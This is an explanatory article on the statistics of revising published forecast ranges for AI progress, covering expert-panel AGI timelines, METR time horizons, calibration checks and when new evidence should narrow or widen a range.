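# Revising Published Forecast Ranges for AI Progress After New Evidence

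## What does a published range for AI progress claim?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) attach probabilities to future outcomes, such as the year in which AI systems will match professionals at some kind of work, or the best score on a test at the end of next year. Researchers, survey panels and forecasting websites publish these forecasts, usually as a best guess with a range around it, and revise them as new systems and results arrive. A revision may move the best guess, narrow or widen the range, or do both. The change in the range is harder to judge, partly because published ranges do not all mean the same thing.

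### One forecast, taken apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how a panel of AI experts answered a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Two questions concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year, assuming this happens. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

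Those three years summarise a predictive distribution, which is the full set of probabilities a forecaster gives to the possible outcomes. The median, 2050, marks the distribution's centre, with half of the probability on either side. The years 2039 and 2065 are the ends of a range, also called a forecast interval, which the forecaster believes has a stated probability of containing the outcome, here 50%. The range is 26 years wide and lopsided, with 11 years below the median and 15 above.

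Readers need a range's stated probability to interpret its width. For a bell-shaped distribution, an 80% range is about 1.9 times as wide as a 50% range, so a reader who compares one group's 80% range with another group's 50% range could wrongly conclude that the second group is more confident.

The numbers also change once the condition "before 2100" is removed. Multiplying each probability by 80%, the chance of AGI before 2100, gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and leaves 20% for "after 2100 or never". AGI then becomes as likely as not sometime between 2050 and 2065. These results are approximate because each published figure is a separate median across experts, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" is a stronger claim than the panel made.

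Readers can just as easily misread what the probability is about. In its first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, and the institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of a rapid-progress world. But an expert who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose that description may well think it very unlikely to be the right one. The institute revised its report after readers raised the problem.

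A single outcome can't show whether a range was too wide or too narrow, so checking takes many forecasts. If the panel agrees in 2036 that AGI exists, the year will fall outside the 50% range of 2039–2065, but half of all 50% ranges should miss. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside ranges of a given stated probability. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If 80 out of 100 outcomes fall inside 50% ranges, the ranges are too wide and the forecasts are overdispersed, while if only 30 do, the ranges are too narrow and the forecasts are underdispersed.

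Yu, Taylor and Meng use "overdispersed" in this sense, to describe a forecast that is too wide for the outcomes, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*. In the statistics of counts, the word instead describes data that vary more than the model allows, which means the model is too narrow. An example is accident counts with a variance well above their mean, when the model requires the two to be equal.

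### Measures of AI ability, and why forecasters count in doublings

The AGI question turns on a vote. Many other forecasts concern a measured quantity, and two measures come up again and again.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes estimates of their time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. To estimate it, METR runs a model on a suite of mostly software tasks, which has contained 228 tasks since METR (2026) enlarged it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the time a human needs. The result applies only to tasks like those in the suite, and METR (2026) estimates that horizons for visual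 computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. According to Epoch AI, single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they no longer separate good models from better ones. The index therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, on which a model ranks higher for doing well on harder benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. A value has concrete meaning only when Epoch AI converts it back into the benchmark scores expected of a model at that level.

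Time horizons have grown exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the metric, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The width of a forecast range for such a quantity is therefore better measured in doublings than in hours. If a forecaster's range for the horizon at some date moves from 2–8 hours to 4–16 hours, its width grows from 6 hours to 12 but remains two doublings. The forecaster expects more progress but is proportionally just as unsure about it as before.

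Counting in doublings also shows how uncertainty about the growth rate compounds over time. If the doubling time could be anywhere from four to seven months, there would be 1.7 to 3 doublings in one year and 3.4 to 6 in two. The fast case would be 2.4 times the slow case after one year and nearly 6 times after two. The Epoch index does not need to be converted to doublings, because Epoch AI models benchmark scores as logistic functions of the index itself, much as METR models success as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length.

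### Quantities, dates and moving targets

In the spring 2026 survey, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon in two ways. The experts' median forecast was that the longest horizon of any model would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, from a baseline of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Their median forecast for the year in which a model would first manage tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success was 2030.

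A forecast of a quantity at a given date and a forecast of the date of a milestone are logically linked. For example, the horizon passes eight hours by the end of 2030 if and only if the best horizon at the end of 2030 is above eight hours. So forecasts of the quantity at every date determine the forecast of the milestone's date.

In practice, people's answers may not be this consistent. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, and the experts allowed a little over eight months for it, or seven months per doubling. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, but a median of 2030 allows three to four years for it. Many of the experts may expect a sharp slowdown, and the two medians may come from different people. But the wording of a question can also change answers a lot.

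The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran among AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers. The survey gave half of the respondents probabilities and asked them for years, and gave the other half years and asked them for probabilities. One question was about when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who had to name the year with a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years from the survey. Those who had to give the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. Two forecasts can therefore differ this much even when the forecasters know the same things about AI.

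Anyone following a forecast through time has to check whether its target stays the same. The institute asked in summer 2025 how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, and asked about 2040 again in spring 2026. A series that forecasts the same outcome at successive dates is a fixed-event forecast. The fixed-years questions in the AI Impacts survey instead cover a set number of years from the survey date, so they refer to new calendar years each time. Epidemic forecasters also use targets that move with the forecast date. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) describes a U.S. forecasting hub that issued predictive distributions for deaths one to four weeks ahead.

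With a moving target, the outcome is always equally far off, so a range of constant width may be reasonable. In a fixed-event series, the outcome gets closer with every survey. If the width still stays the same, the forecaster has, on balance, learned nothing about the outcome as it approached, which needs an explanation.

### Whose uncertainty is it?

Published ranges for AI progress come from simulation models, expert panels and crowd platforms. In a simulation model, the modeler chooses a distribution for each input, such as the doubling time or the level of ability that a milestone requires. A computer draws values from these distributions thousands of times, and the modeler takes a range from the resulting dates. The width of the range reflects the modeler's doubts about the inputs, but it reflects doubt about the model's structure only if the modeler includes it. Panels collect forecasts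 from selected people at set times. Crowd platforms such as Metaculus combine forecasts that anyone can enter and later change.

With a panel or a crowd there are many predictive distributions to summarise, and a single published range can summarise them in quite different ways. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first report on the institute's panel, work through an example. The experts forecast what share of U.S. work hours would involve help from generative AI in 2030, and each gave a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The median expert's central figure was 18%. Around it the report gives three ranges:

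| What the range describes | How to compute it | Share of work hours in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The typical member's own uncertainty | From the median of all 25th percentiles to the median of all 75th percentiles | 9% to 28% |
| Disagreement between members | The middle half of the members' central figures | 9% to 30% |
| Own uncertainty and disagreement together | The middle half of a mixture of all members' distributions | 7.3% to 34.6% |

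The 9–28% and 9–30% ranges look almost alike, and a reader couldn't tell from the numbers which is which. If every expert adopted the same central figure but stayed as uncertain as before, the 9–30% range would shrink to a point, while the 9–28% range would stay the same.

The mixture, or linear pool, is the weighted average of the members' probabilities. Since the survey collects only three points from each expert, Murphy and colleagues first fit a smooth curve to those points, a beta distribution for quantities with a limit at both ends and a gamma distribution for those with a limit at one end. They warn that the tails are less reliable, because everything beyond the outer two points is extrapolation. They then split the variance of the mixture, the expected squared distance from its mean, by a standard identity:

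total variance = average of the members' own variances + variance of the members' means

For the work-hours question, 53% of the total variance came from the experts' own uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between them. Across all questions of this type, the shares were 49% and 51%. Width scales with the square root of variance, so when the experts' own uncertainty accounts for about half of the variance, the mixture is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's distribution.

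The AGI range of 2039 to 2065 is most probably a typical-member range. The report uses "the median expert gives a 25% chance" to mean the median of the experts' 25th percentiles. On that reading, the range leaves out the experts' disagreement about where the centre lies. If the uncertainty on the AGI question split the way it did on the average question, a pooled 50% range would span about 37 years instead of 26. This estimate is rough at best, because the distribution is lopsided and stops at 2100.

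Evidence from economics suggests that disagreement among forecasters can't stand in for their uncertainty, though it is much easier to collect. Forecasters can all give the same number and still be very unsure of it. In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Rich and Tracy (2018) studied the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and found no economically significant relationship between disagreement and uncertainty, in calm or volatile periods.

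The pooled range is also not automatically the best forecast. Murphy and colleagues note that mixing well-calibrated forecasts yields a miscalibrated one, and Yu and colleagues describe the typical fault as overdispersion, meaning that the forecast is too spread out. Their alternative is to average the percentiles. If two equally confident forecasters give 50% ranges of 2030–2040 and 2050–2060, averaging their percentiles gives 2040–2050, which is as wide as each original range. Mixing their probabilities gives roughly 2035–2055, which is twice as wide. The averaged range keeps each forecaster's confidence but centres on years that both thought unlikely, while the mixture is wider because it allows for either of them being right.

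Adamczewski's reanalysis shows how much such choices can change a headline forecast. He merged the question about all tasks with a near-identical one about all occupations, took the median of the experts' distributions, and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The earlier method kept the questions separate and averaged the probabilities. For the same three probabilities, it gave 2031, 2047 and 2110 for tasks, and 2051, 2110 and 2843 for occupations. Part of the difference comes from the questions' wording and part from how the answers were combined, since the median always gave a more concentrated distribution than the mean in his comparisons. He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

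He is much surer that a summary should also show the spread of opinion. For 2048, a quarter of the experts gave full automation a chance below 1% and another quarter gave it a chance above 60%. The combined figure of 20% hides this spread. The shaded band on earlier charts of the survey was a 95% bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the respondents to estimate how much their average would vary between samples. With a large sample, that band is narrow even when the respondents disagree widely. A band holding 95% of the individual forecasts would have covered almost the entire chart.

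## Why should a range usually narrow when its centre moves?

Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 2034, give or take several years, and a new result moves that estimate to 2031. The new range should usually be narrower than the old one, because the forecaster had to allow for every result that might have come in and now knows which one did. Simply sliding the whole range three years earlier would usually leave it too wide.

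The law of total variance, used earlier to split a panel's variance into the members' own uncertainty and their disagreement, also gives the size of the correction. It applies equally to one forecaster over time, with the results that might arrive next in place of the panel's members.

### Movement in the centre comes out of the width

Call the outcome Y, the forecaster's mean today m₀, and the mean after the next result m₁. The error in today's forecast has two parts:

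Y − m₀ = (Y − m₁) + (m₁ − m₀)

Now square both sides and average over everything the forecaster thinks could happen. Squaring produces a cross term, twice the product of the two parts, but this averages to zero. Whatever the result turns out to be, m₁ is the mean of Y given that result, so the errors that remain cancel on average. This leaves

old variance = expected new variance + variance of the new mean

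The left-hand side is fixed before the result arrives, so the more the forecaster expects the result to move the centre, the smaller the variance must be afterwards, on average.

Suppose the forecast has a mean of 2034 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5 years, so its variance is 25. The forecaster thinks the next result will move the mean to either 2031 or 2037, with equal probability. Both are three years from 2034, so the variance of the new mean is 9, and the variance of the revised forecast must average 25 minus 9, or 16. If the revised forecast has the same variance in both cases, its standard deviation is 4 years. An 80% range is about 2.6 standard deviations wide when the distribution is bell-shaped, so it shrinks from about 13 years to about 10.

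The table below repeats the calculation for results of different importance. "Typical movement" is the square root of the forecaster's expected squared movement. The last column assumes bell-shaped distributions.

| Typical movement of the centre, as a share of the old standard deviation | Correct new width, as a share of the old width | Coverage of an "80%" range that keeps its old width |
|---|---|---|
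| 10% | 99.5% | 80% |
| 20% | 98% | 81% |
| 40% | 92% | 84% |
| 60% | 80% | 89% |
| 80% | 60% | 97% |

A range should therefore narrow very little after minor news. A forecaster who reports whole years can leave the width unchanged after a small revision, because rounding would hide the difference. Keeping the same width is an error after an important result, or after many minor ones.

How much a range should usually narrow depends on how far the forecaster expected the centre to move before seeing the result, not on how far it then moved. A result that lands exactly on the old estimate leaves the centre unchanged, but it could have landed elsewhere, and the forecaster has now ruled that out. The forecaster can therefore have good reason to publish a narrower range around the same centre.

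No result available today can remove all of the variance. A forecast for the end of next year is uncertain partly because nobody knows the current trend exactly, and partly because nobody knows what laboratories will do in the meantime. Today's evaluations reduce only the uncertainty about the trend. If future events account for 16 of the 25 units of variance in the example, even perfect knowledge of the trend leaves a standard deviation of 4 years. *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke, 2023) uses the law of total variance in this way to find which sources of uncertainty contribute most to the length of a prediction interval.

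### One result, worked through

The arithmetic is simplest when the forecast and the errors in the new result both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Precision is one divided by the variance. The new precision is the old precision plus the precision of the result, and the new mean is the average of the old mean and the result, weighted by their precisions. Cook (2026) points out in *Posterior variance* that every new data point in this model lowers the variance.

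In an invented example, a forecast of the longest time horizon that any AI model will have at the end of the year is centred on 4 hours. Its uncertainty is measured in doublings, with a variance of 1, so one standard deviation is one doubling. The 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side, from 1.6 to 9.7 hours.

A new evaluation then gives an estimate of 16 hours, two doublings above the centre, also with an error variance of 1. The precision rises from 1 to 2, so the variance falls to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.71 doublings. The old mean and the new result have equal weight, so the new centre is halfway between them in doublings, at 8 hours. The correct 80% range now extends 0.91 doublings to each side, from 4.3 to 15 hours.

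A forecaster who moves the centre to 8 hours but keeps the old width publishes a range of 3.3 to 19.4 hours and calls it an 80% range. The range still extends 1.28 doublings to each side, but that is now 1.81 standard deviations, so it covers about 93% of outcomes. The error is proportionally larger for extreme outcomes. An outcome far above the centre to which the forecaster gives a 5% chance will occur about 1% of the time. People who rely on the forecast will therefore prepare too much for very fast or very slow progress.

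The correct range has narrowed from 2.6 doublings to 1.8, although its width in hours has grown from about 8 to nearly 11.

The 93% figure assumes that the forecaster moves the centre by the right amount. If the forecaster instead drops the old estimate and adopts 16 hours, the error in the new forecast is the error in the evaluation, which has a variance of 1, the same as the old forecast had. The old width would then be correct, and an 80% range would cover 80% of outcomes, but only because the forecaster has thrown away as much information as the evaluation supplied.

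### How to detect ranges that are too wide

Coverage at one stated probability is a coarse check because it records only whether each outcome fell inside the range. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) uses a finer check, the probability integral transform (PIT), which draws on the whole predictive distribution. The PIT is the probability that the forecaster gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecaster gave a 30% chance to a score of 62 or less, and the score is 62, the PIT is 0.3.

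If forecasts are calibrated, their PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. If the forecasts are too wide, outcomes land near the centre too often, so the PIT values cluster around 0.5 and their variance is below 1/12. If the forecasts are too narrow, too many PIT values lie near 0 and 1, and the variance is above 1/12, up to a maximum of 1/4. Gneiting and Ranjan use this comparison with 1/12 to define overdispersed and underdispersed forecasts.

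One of their examples fits the forecaster who moves only the centre. The outcome Y is the sum of two independent normal quantities, X and a remainder ε, each with variance 1. The forecaster learns X, centres the forecast on it, and states a standard deviation of σ. Since only ε is still unknown, the correct σ is 1. The PIT variance in this example works out as

PIT variance = arcsin(1 / (1 + σ²)) / 2π

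which gives 1/12 when σ is 1. Gneiting and Ranjan simulated 10,000 outcomes for three values of σ. With σ at 0.75 the histogram of PIT values was U-shaped, with σ at 1 it was flat, and with σ at 1.25 it had a hump in the middle. The formula gives variances of 0.111, 0.083 and 0.064 for these.

Before learning X, the forecaster faced a variance of 2. If the forecaster centres the forecast on X but keeps that variance, the stated σ is √2, or 1.41, and the PIT variance is 0.054. The stated variance is then twice the correct one. The time-horizon forecaster who kept the old width makes the same error by the same factor.

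For calibrated forecasts, the test needs about 26 independent outcomes before the gap between 0.083 and 0.054 reaches two standard errors. Many AI forecasts depend on the same few models and trends, so their outcomes may not be independent.

Misplaced centres can also cause a low PIT variance. If forecasters kept underestimating AI progress, for example, their ranges might have the correct width but centres that are always one standard deviation too low. Their PIT values would then bunch near the top of the scale, with a variance of about 0.056, almost the same as for the overly wide forecasts. The bias would show up in the average PIT value, which would be 0.76 instead of 0.5. Anyone who looked only at the variance would tell these forecasters to narrow their ranges, which would make their forecasts worse.

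A forecaster can also be calibrated without learning from the evidence. In a related example, Gneiting and Ranjan include a "climatological" forecaster, who always gives the long-run distribution of outcomes and is perfectly calibrated. In the setting above, that distribution has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. A forecaster who learns X but keeps the variance at 2 has half the average squared error, yet fails the calibration test. Gneiting and Ranjan therefore aim for forecasts that are as sharp, meaning as concentrated, as calibration allows. By that standard, both forecasters fall short of one who learns X and narrows the range to match the smaller error.

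### Keeping count over many revisions

AI forecasters revise their estimates repeatedly, and each revision may be too small to show how the width of the range should change. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove a theorem about a whole series of revisions by a Bayesian, someone who updates by the rules of probability. In its basic form, the theorem deals with a yes-or-no event.

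If the current belief in the event is p, uncertainty is p(1 − p), the variance of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. A Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, over any period and for any kind of evidence.

They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the event "both come up heads". The belief starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16.

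- If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to 0 and stays there. The movement is 0.25², or 1/16.
- If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 50%, and the second toss takes it to 0 or 100%. The movement is 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16.

Each case has a probability of one half, so the expected movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. Different evidence about an event with a 25% chance could move the probability in many small steps or one large jump, but the expected total movement would still be 3/16 as long as the evidence eventually settled whether the event happened.

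Augenblick and Rabin extend the theorem to forecasts of a quantity. The expected sum of squared movements in the mean equals the expected fall in the variance. If the series runs until the outcome is known, that sum equals the variance of the first forecast, which is 25 for the milestone forecast with a standard deviation of 5 years. Twenty-five moves of one year would give that total, as would a hundred moves of six months or a single move of five years. The sum includes the last move, from the final forecast to the actual date.

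Small revisions can therefore add up to a large change in width. If each revision typically moves the mean by six months, the first should lower the standard deviation only from 5 years to 4.97. After 50 such revisions, the variance should have halved and the standard deviation should be about 3.5 years. A forecaster who judges each revision by itself might keep the width unchanged all 50 times because each reduction seems too small to matter, and end up with a range that is 41% too wide.

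If a forecaster moves the centre of a range without becoming more certain, the stated width may be out of date, or the forecaster may be moving the centre too far. Augenblick and Rabin show that people who give too little weight to what they already believed, a bias known as base-rate neglect, change their minds more than a Bayesian would and end up less certain. The forecaster who jumped straight to 16 hours made an extreme version of this mistake. People who underreact to evidence move too little for the amount their uncertainty falls.

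#### One percentage point at a time

Thomas Kwa uses the same reasoning in the forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* to estimate how often a well-informed person's beliefs should change. In his example, the person's probability that AI will end in disaster for humanity starts at 50% and moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0 or 100%. The initial uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and each step contributes 0.01² = 0.0001 of movement. Reaching certainty therefore takes 0.25 / 0.0001 = 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, that would mean four or five steps a week.

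The average number of revisions falls with the square of their size, from 100 for steps of five points to 25 for steps of ten. One reader of the post noticed that their own probability often moved by five points within one to three weeks. Over ten years, 100 such moves would average a little less than one a month, so the reader concluded that they were updating too much.

Other readers objected that beliefs need not move in equal steps. One of them, Lawrence, pointed out that individual paths can differ greatly from the average. A belief that starts at 1% and moves in one-point steps takes 99 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%, but half the time it reaches zero on the first step. He also described a person who spreads a 50% chance of disaster evenly over the next ten years and whose only evidence is whether it has happened yet. This person's belief would typically move by about a tenth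 of a point a week, with one very large jump if the disaster came.

Kwa and Lawrence later agreed that some models imply a one-point change in most weeks and others don't. Kwa thinks frequent small updates are reasonable for AI, while Lawrence is unsure whether that applies to most people. Kwa added that he wasn't advising anyone to try to make more one-point updates. The theorem fixes the expected value of the total movement, but the number of steps depends on how the evidence arrives. For AI, a single model release may supply as much evidence as months of ordinary news.

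#### What a record of revisions can and can't show

Augenblick and Rabin also derive limits on how much movement is plausible in a single series. If a belief starts at 50% and the question eventually resolves, total movement can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, and a more elaborate proof lowers the threshold from 5 to about 2.07. There is no similar limit for too little movement. For example, if a politician will win unless he commits a gaffe, an observer is right to raise the estimated chance of a win very slightly each day that passes without one.

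For forecasts of a quantity, the record must include the width of the range as well as its centre. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of means, however erratic, could come from a Bayesian if the spread of possible outcomes is unknown. A forecast that swings between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times looks absurd for a quantity that must be 0 or 1, but it might be sensible if there were a tiny chance of an outcome in the billions. So when a forecaster publishes only a central date for AGI, critics can't prove from the swings in that date alone that the forecaster overreacts to news.

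Comparing movement with uncertainty reduction also doesn't reveal whether someone has missed evidence. Someone who never sees a particular result can still hold beliefs that are correct for the evidence they did see, and their movement and uncertainty reduction will then match on average. The climatological forecaster passes the calibration test for the same reason.

### Which revisions should be predictable?

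Forecasters should not be able to predict which way their mean will move next. If a forecaster in 2026 expects to hold a later mean date in 2027, they already have reason to give a later date now. Economists often test forecasters by checking whether past information predicts their next revision.

Changes in a range's width can be predictable, unlike changes in its centre. In the time-horizon example, the variance falls from 1 to 0.5 whatever the evaluation finds, so the forecaster can announce the new width before knowing where the new centre will be. In *Understanding revisions to density forecasts*, Mitchell (2007) makes the general point about whole predictive distributions, measuring the change from one to the next with the Kullback-Leibler information criterion, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. These changes can be predictable even when the forecaster uses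 all information efficiently, while changes in the mean cannot.

Predictable narrowing therefore doesn't show that a forecaster reacted slowly. Tracy, Clements and Rich (2024) make a related criticism of earlier research, which applied tests designed for means to forecasters' variances. Bayesian learning about a fixed outcome should make variances decline as the outcome's date approaches, so they test for that decline instead.

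The ends of a range also move predictably. In the 2034 example, the 80% range runs from about mid-2027 to mid-2040. After the next result, it will be centred on either 2031 or 2037 and extend about five years to each side. Across the two cases, the early end will average about 2029 and the late end about 2039. The forecaster should therefore expect the early end to move later and the late end to move earlier, without expecting any change in the mean.

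The rule that beliefs should not drift still holds for the probability of any particular event. The chance that the milestone arrives by 2029 is the mean of a quantity that is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so the forecaster can't expect this chance to rise or fall. Mitchell's test relies on this fact. He extracts the probability of one event from each distribution in the series and checks whether its revisions are independent of one another. The same could be done with AI forecasts. A yearly record of the stated chance of AGI by 2035 would show drift more clearly than a record of the range's end points, where some drift is expected.

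### When is it right to keep the old width?

The law of total variance concerns averages, so a single result can still leave the range as wide as before, or wider. In the coin example, heads on the first toss raises the variance from 3/16 to 1/4, while tails reduces it to zero. Surprising data can widen the range in many models. *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance* (Cook, 2026) shows this for the estimate of an unknown success rate.

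When a forecast is of a date, it can be right to move the centre of the range and keep its width. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each year, provided it has not arrived already. The mean wait is 10 years and the variance is 90. There is a 90% chance that the first year passes without the milestone. The remaining wait then has the same distribution as before, so the mean date moves one year later and the width does not change. If the milestone does arrive in that year, the mean date moves nine years earlier and the variance falls to zero. The new variance therefore averages 81, and the variance of the new mean is 9, which add up to the original 90.

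So someone who pushes a forecast back by a year every year, always with the same width, may be updating correctly. AI forecasters usually publish a median as the centre, and in this example the median even drifts in a predictable direction. It starts at seven years away, then has a 90% chance of moving one year later and a 10% chance of moving six years earlier, so on average it moves 0.3 years later. But this defence works only for a forecaster who learns nothing during the year except that the milestone has not arrived. People who follow AI learn much more from each year's models and evaluations, and some of it bears on how long the wait will be.

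A more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes that the first range is calibrated. The law describes how a forecaster's own variances should relate to each other, and they can satisfy it while all being too small. *Are professional forecasters Bayesian* reports evidence that some economic forecasters state too little uncertainty in the first quarter of the year and revise it upward in the second or third.

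Suppose that in the time-horizon example the forecaster states a variance of 1 when the correct variance is 2, so the first "80%" range covers only about 64% of outcomes. When the evaluation arrives, the forecaster gives it a weight of one half instead of the two thirds it deserves, and the new centre doesn't move far enough. Narrowing the range by the usual calculation then gives about 70% coverage, while keeping the old width gives about 86%. Keeping the old width is therefore closer to the stated 80%, missing it by 6 percentage points rather than 10.

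If the correct variance were 3, keeping the old width would give exactly 80% coverage, and narrowing the range would give 64%. The two policies are about equally far off when the forecaster's first 80% ranges covered around two thirds of outcomes. If those ranges covered less than that, keeping the width does less harm, at least after one result of this quality and for readers who mind ranges that are too wide as much as ranges that are too narrow. The choice therefore depends on how well the forecaster's earlier ranges have performed, which for AI can be checked against past outcomes.

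Keeping the original width compensates for a centre that has moved too little, but it does not correct the centre. A forecaster who recognised that the original variance should have been 2 would give the evaluation a weight of two thirds and move the centre to about 10 hours. The correct range would then extend 1.05 doublings to each side, which is wider than the 0.91 from the usual calculation but narrower than the 1.28 the forecaster first published.

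## When should new evidence widen a range?

In the time-horizon example, no result could widen the range, because the forecaster already knew how noisy the evidence was and what kind of trend it reflected. People who forecast AI progress don't know either of these for certain, so they can learn from a result that the outcome is harder to predict than they thought. Their range should then widen.

### When the noise level is unknown

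Suppose a forecaster is predicting how many doublings above or below an established trend the next leading model's time horizon will land. From past models, the forecaster estimates that these deviations have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and gives each estimate the weight of four observations.

Kevin Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, derives the update for this case. If the next model lands x doublings from the centre, the new estimate of the noise variance is

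(4 × 1 + 0.8x²) / 5

The four earlier observations each contribute a variance of 1. The new one contributes its squared distance from the centre, reduced by a fifth because the centre is uncertain. To predict the next model, the forecaster multiplies the resulting variance estimate by 1.2 because the average is still uncertain.

The resulting predictive distribution is a t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. Its scale plays the part of the standard deviation.

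| Where the new model lands | Squared scale of the next forecast | Width of the 80% range, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 1.25 | 3.4 |
| On the centre | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| 1.23 doublings away | 1.25 | 3.3 |
| 3 doublings away | 2.69 | 4.8 |

A forecaster who knew that the noise variance was exactly 1 would go from 1.25 to 1.2 in every row. When the noise is unknown, a result close to the centre suggests that models scatter less than expected, and a distant one suggests more. The squared scale stays the same when the result is about 1.23 doublings from the centre. The 80% range stays the same at about 1.4 doublings, slightly further out, because the tails become slightly lighter with each observation.

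If the surprising result was 3 doublings above trend, the centre moves only a fifth of the way towards it, from 0 to 0.6. The 80% range widens from between −1.7 and 1.7 to between −1.8 and 3.0, almost entirely on the side of the surprise.

Variance still falls on average, even though some results raise it. The variance of a t-distribution is larger than its squared scale, and here it starts at 2.5. A result 3 doublings from the centre raises it to 4.5, while a result at the centre lowers it to 1.6. About one result in five should raise it. Averaged over everything the forecaster thought might happen, the new variance is 2.4, and the remaining 0.1 is the variance of the new mean.

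The 2011 blog post *Adding more information can make the variance go up* explains the effect by treating a t-distribution as a mixture of bell curves with the same mean and different variances. An extreme value is evidence for the wider curves. A rise in variance doesn't mean the forecaster was too certain before, though one reader commented that it does. The initial variance of 2.5 was correct given what the forecaster knew, since it already allowed for the chance that models scatter widely, and the surprise made that chance higher.

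Another reader of the post had seen the same effect in election forecasting. One more poll usually makes the forecast for election day more certain, but a poll that shows opinion to be more volatile than the forecaster assumed can make it less certain, because opinion could move further before the vote. Similarly, if a surprising AI model suggests that progress comes in larger jumps, a forecast for two years ahead has to allow for several more large jumps.

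A wider range of this kind should last for a while. In the example, the squared scale falls back below 1.25 only after five further results, all exactly on the new centre.

#### Pass rates

Pass-or-fail results vary most when the success rate is 50% and hardly at all when it is near 0% or 100%. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict how an AI system will do on a benchmark from at most 31 of its results, starting from a prior estimate that counts for as much as two results. They note that an unexpected outcome can raise the variance by moving the estimated rate towards 50%.

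If the prior estimate is 50% and a system passes its first six tasks, their formula puts the pass rate at 88%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A seventh pass lowers the standard deviation to 10 points, while a failure raises it to 13. Only a surprising outcome can raise it. According to Cook, an outcome always lowers the standard deviation if the odds against it were 2 to 1 or less, and the odds against this failure were 7 to 1.

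The range has a maximum width. Ergun and colleagues show that the variance after n results is never more than 1/(4(n + 3)), so after 31 results the standard deviation is at most 8.6 percentage points. They warn that the formula assumes every task in a benchmark is equally hard for the system, and that they haven't checked how often its intervals contain the true value.

### When two trend models compete

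Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend, and individual forecasters are sometimes undecided. Some think time horizons grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Others think they grow faster, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. A forecaster who takes both views seriously can give each a weight and publish the mixture.

Suppose each model gives a forecast with a variance of 1, in doublings, and their means lie 3 doublings apart. If the faster model has weight p, the variance of the mixture is

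1 + 9p(1 − p)

where the 1 is each model's own variance and the rest comes from the disagreement between them. A forecaster who gives the faster model a 10% weight has a variance of 1.81. Evidence that is nine times as likely under the faster model brings the weights to 50/50 and raises the variance to 3.25. The 80% range widens from 3.3 to 4.7 doublings.

If more evidence of the same kind arrives, the weight on the faster model rises to 90% and the variance returns to 1.81. Over the two updates, the mean has risen from 0.3 to 1.5 to 2.7 doublings above the slower model's forecast. A forecaster switching from one model to the other should therefore expect to be less certain partway through. When the weights are even, the mean is also a poor summary, because an outcome 1.5 doublings above the slower forecast is less likely than one at either model's own mean. Readers would learn more from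 seeing the two forecasts separately.

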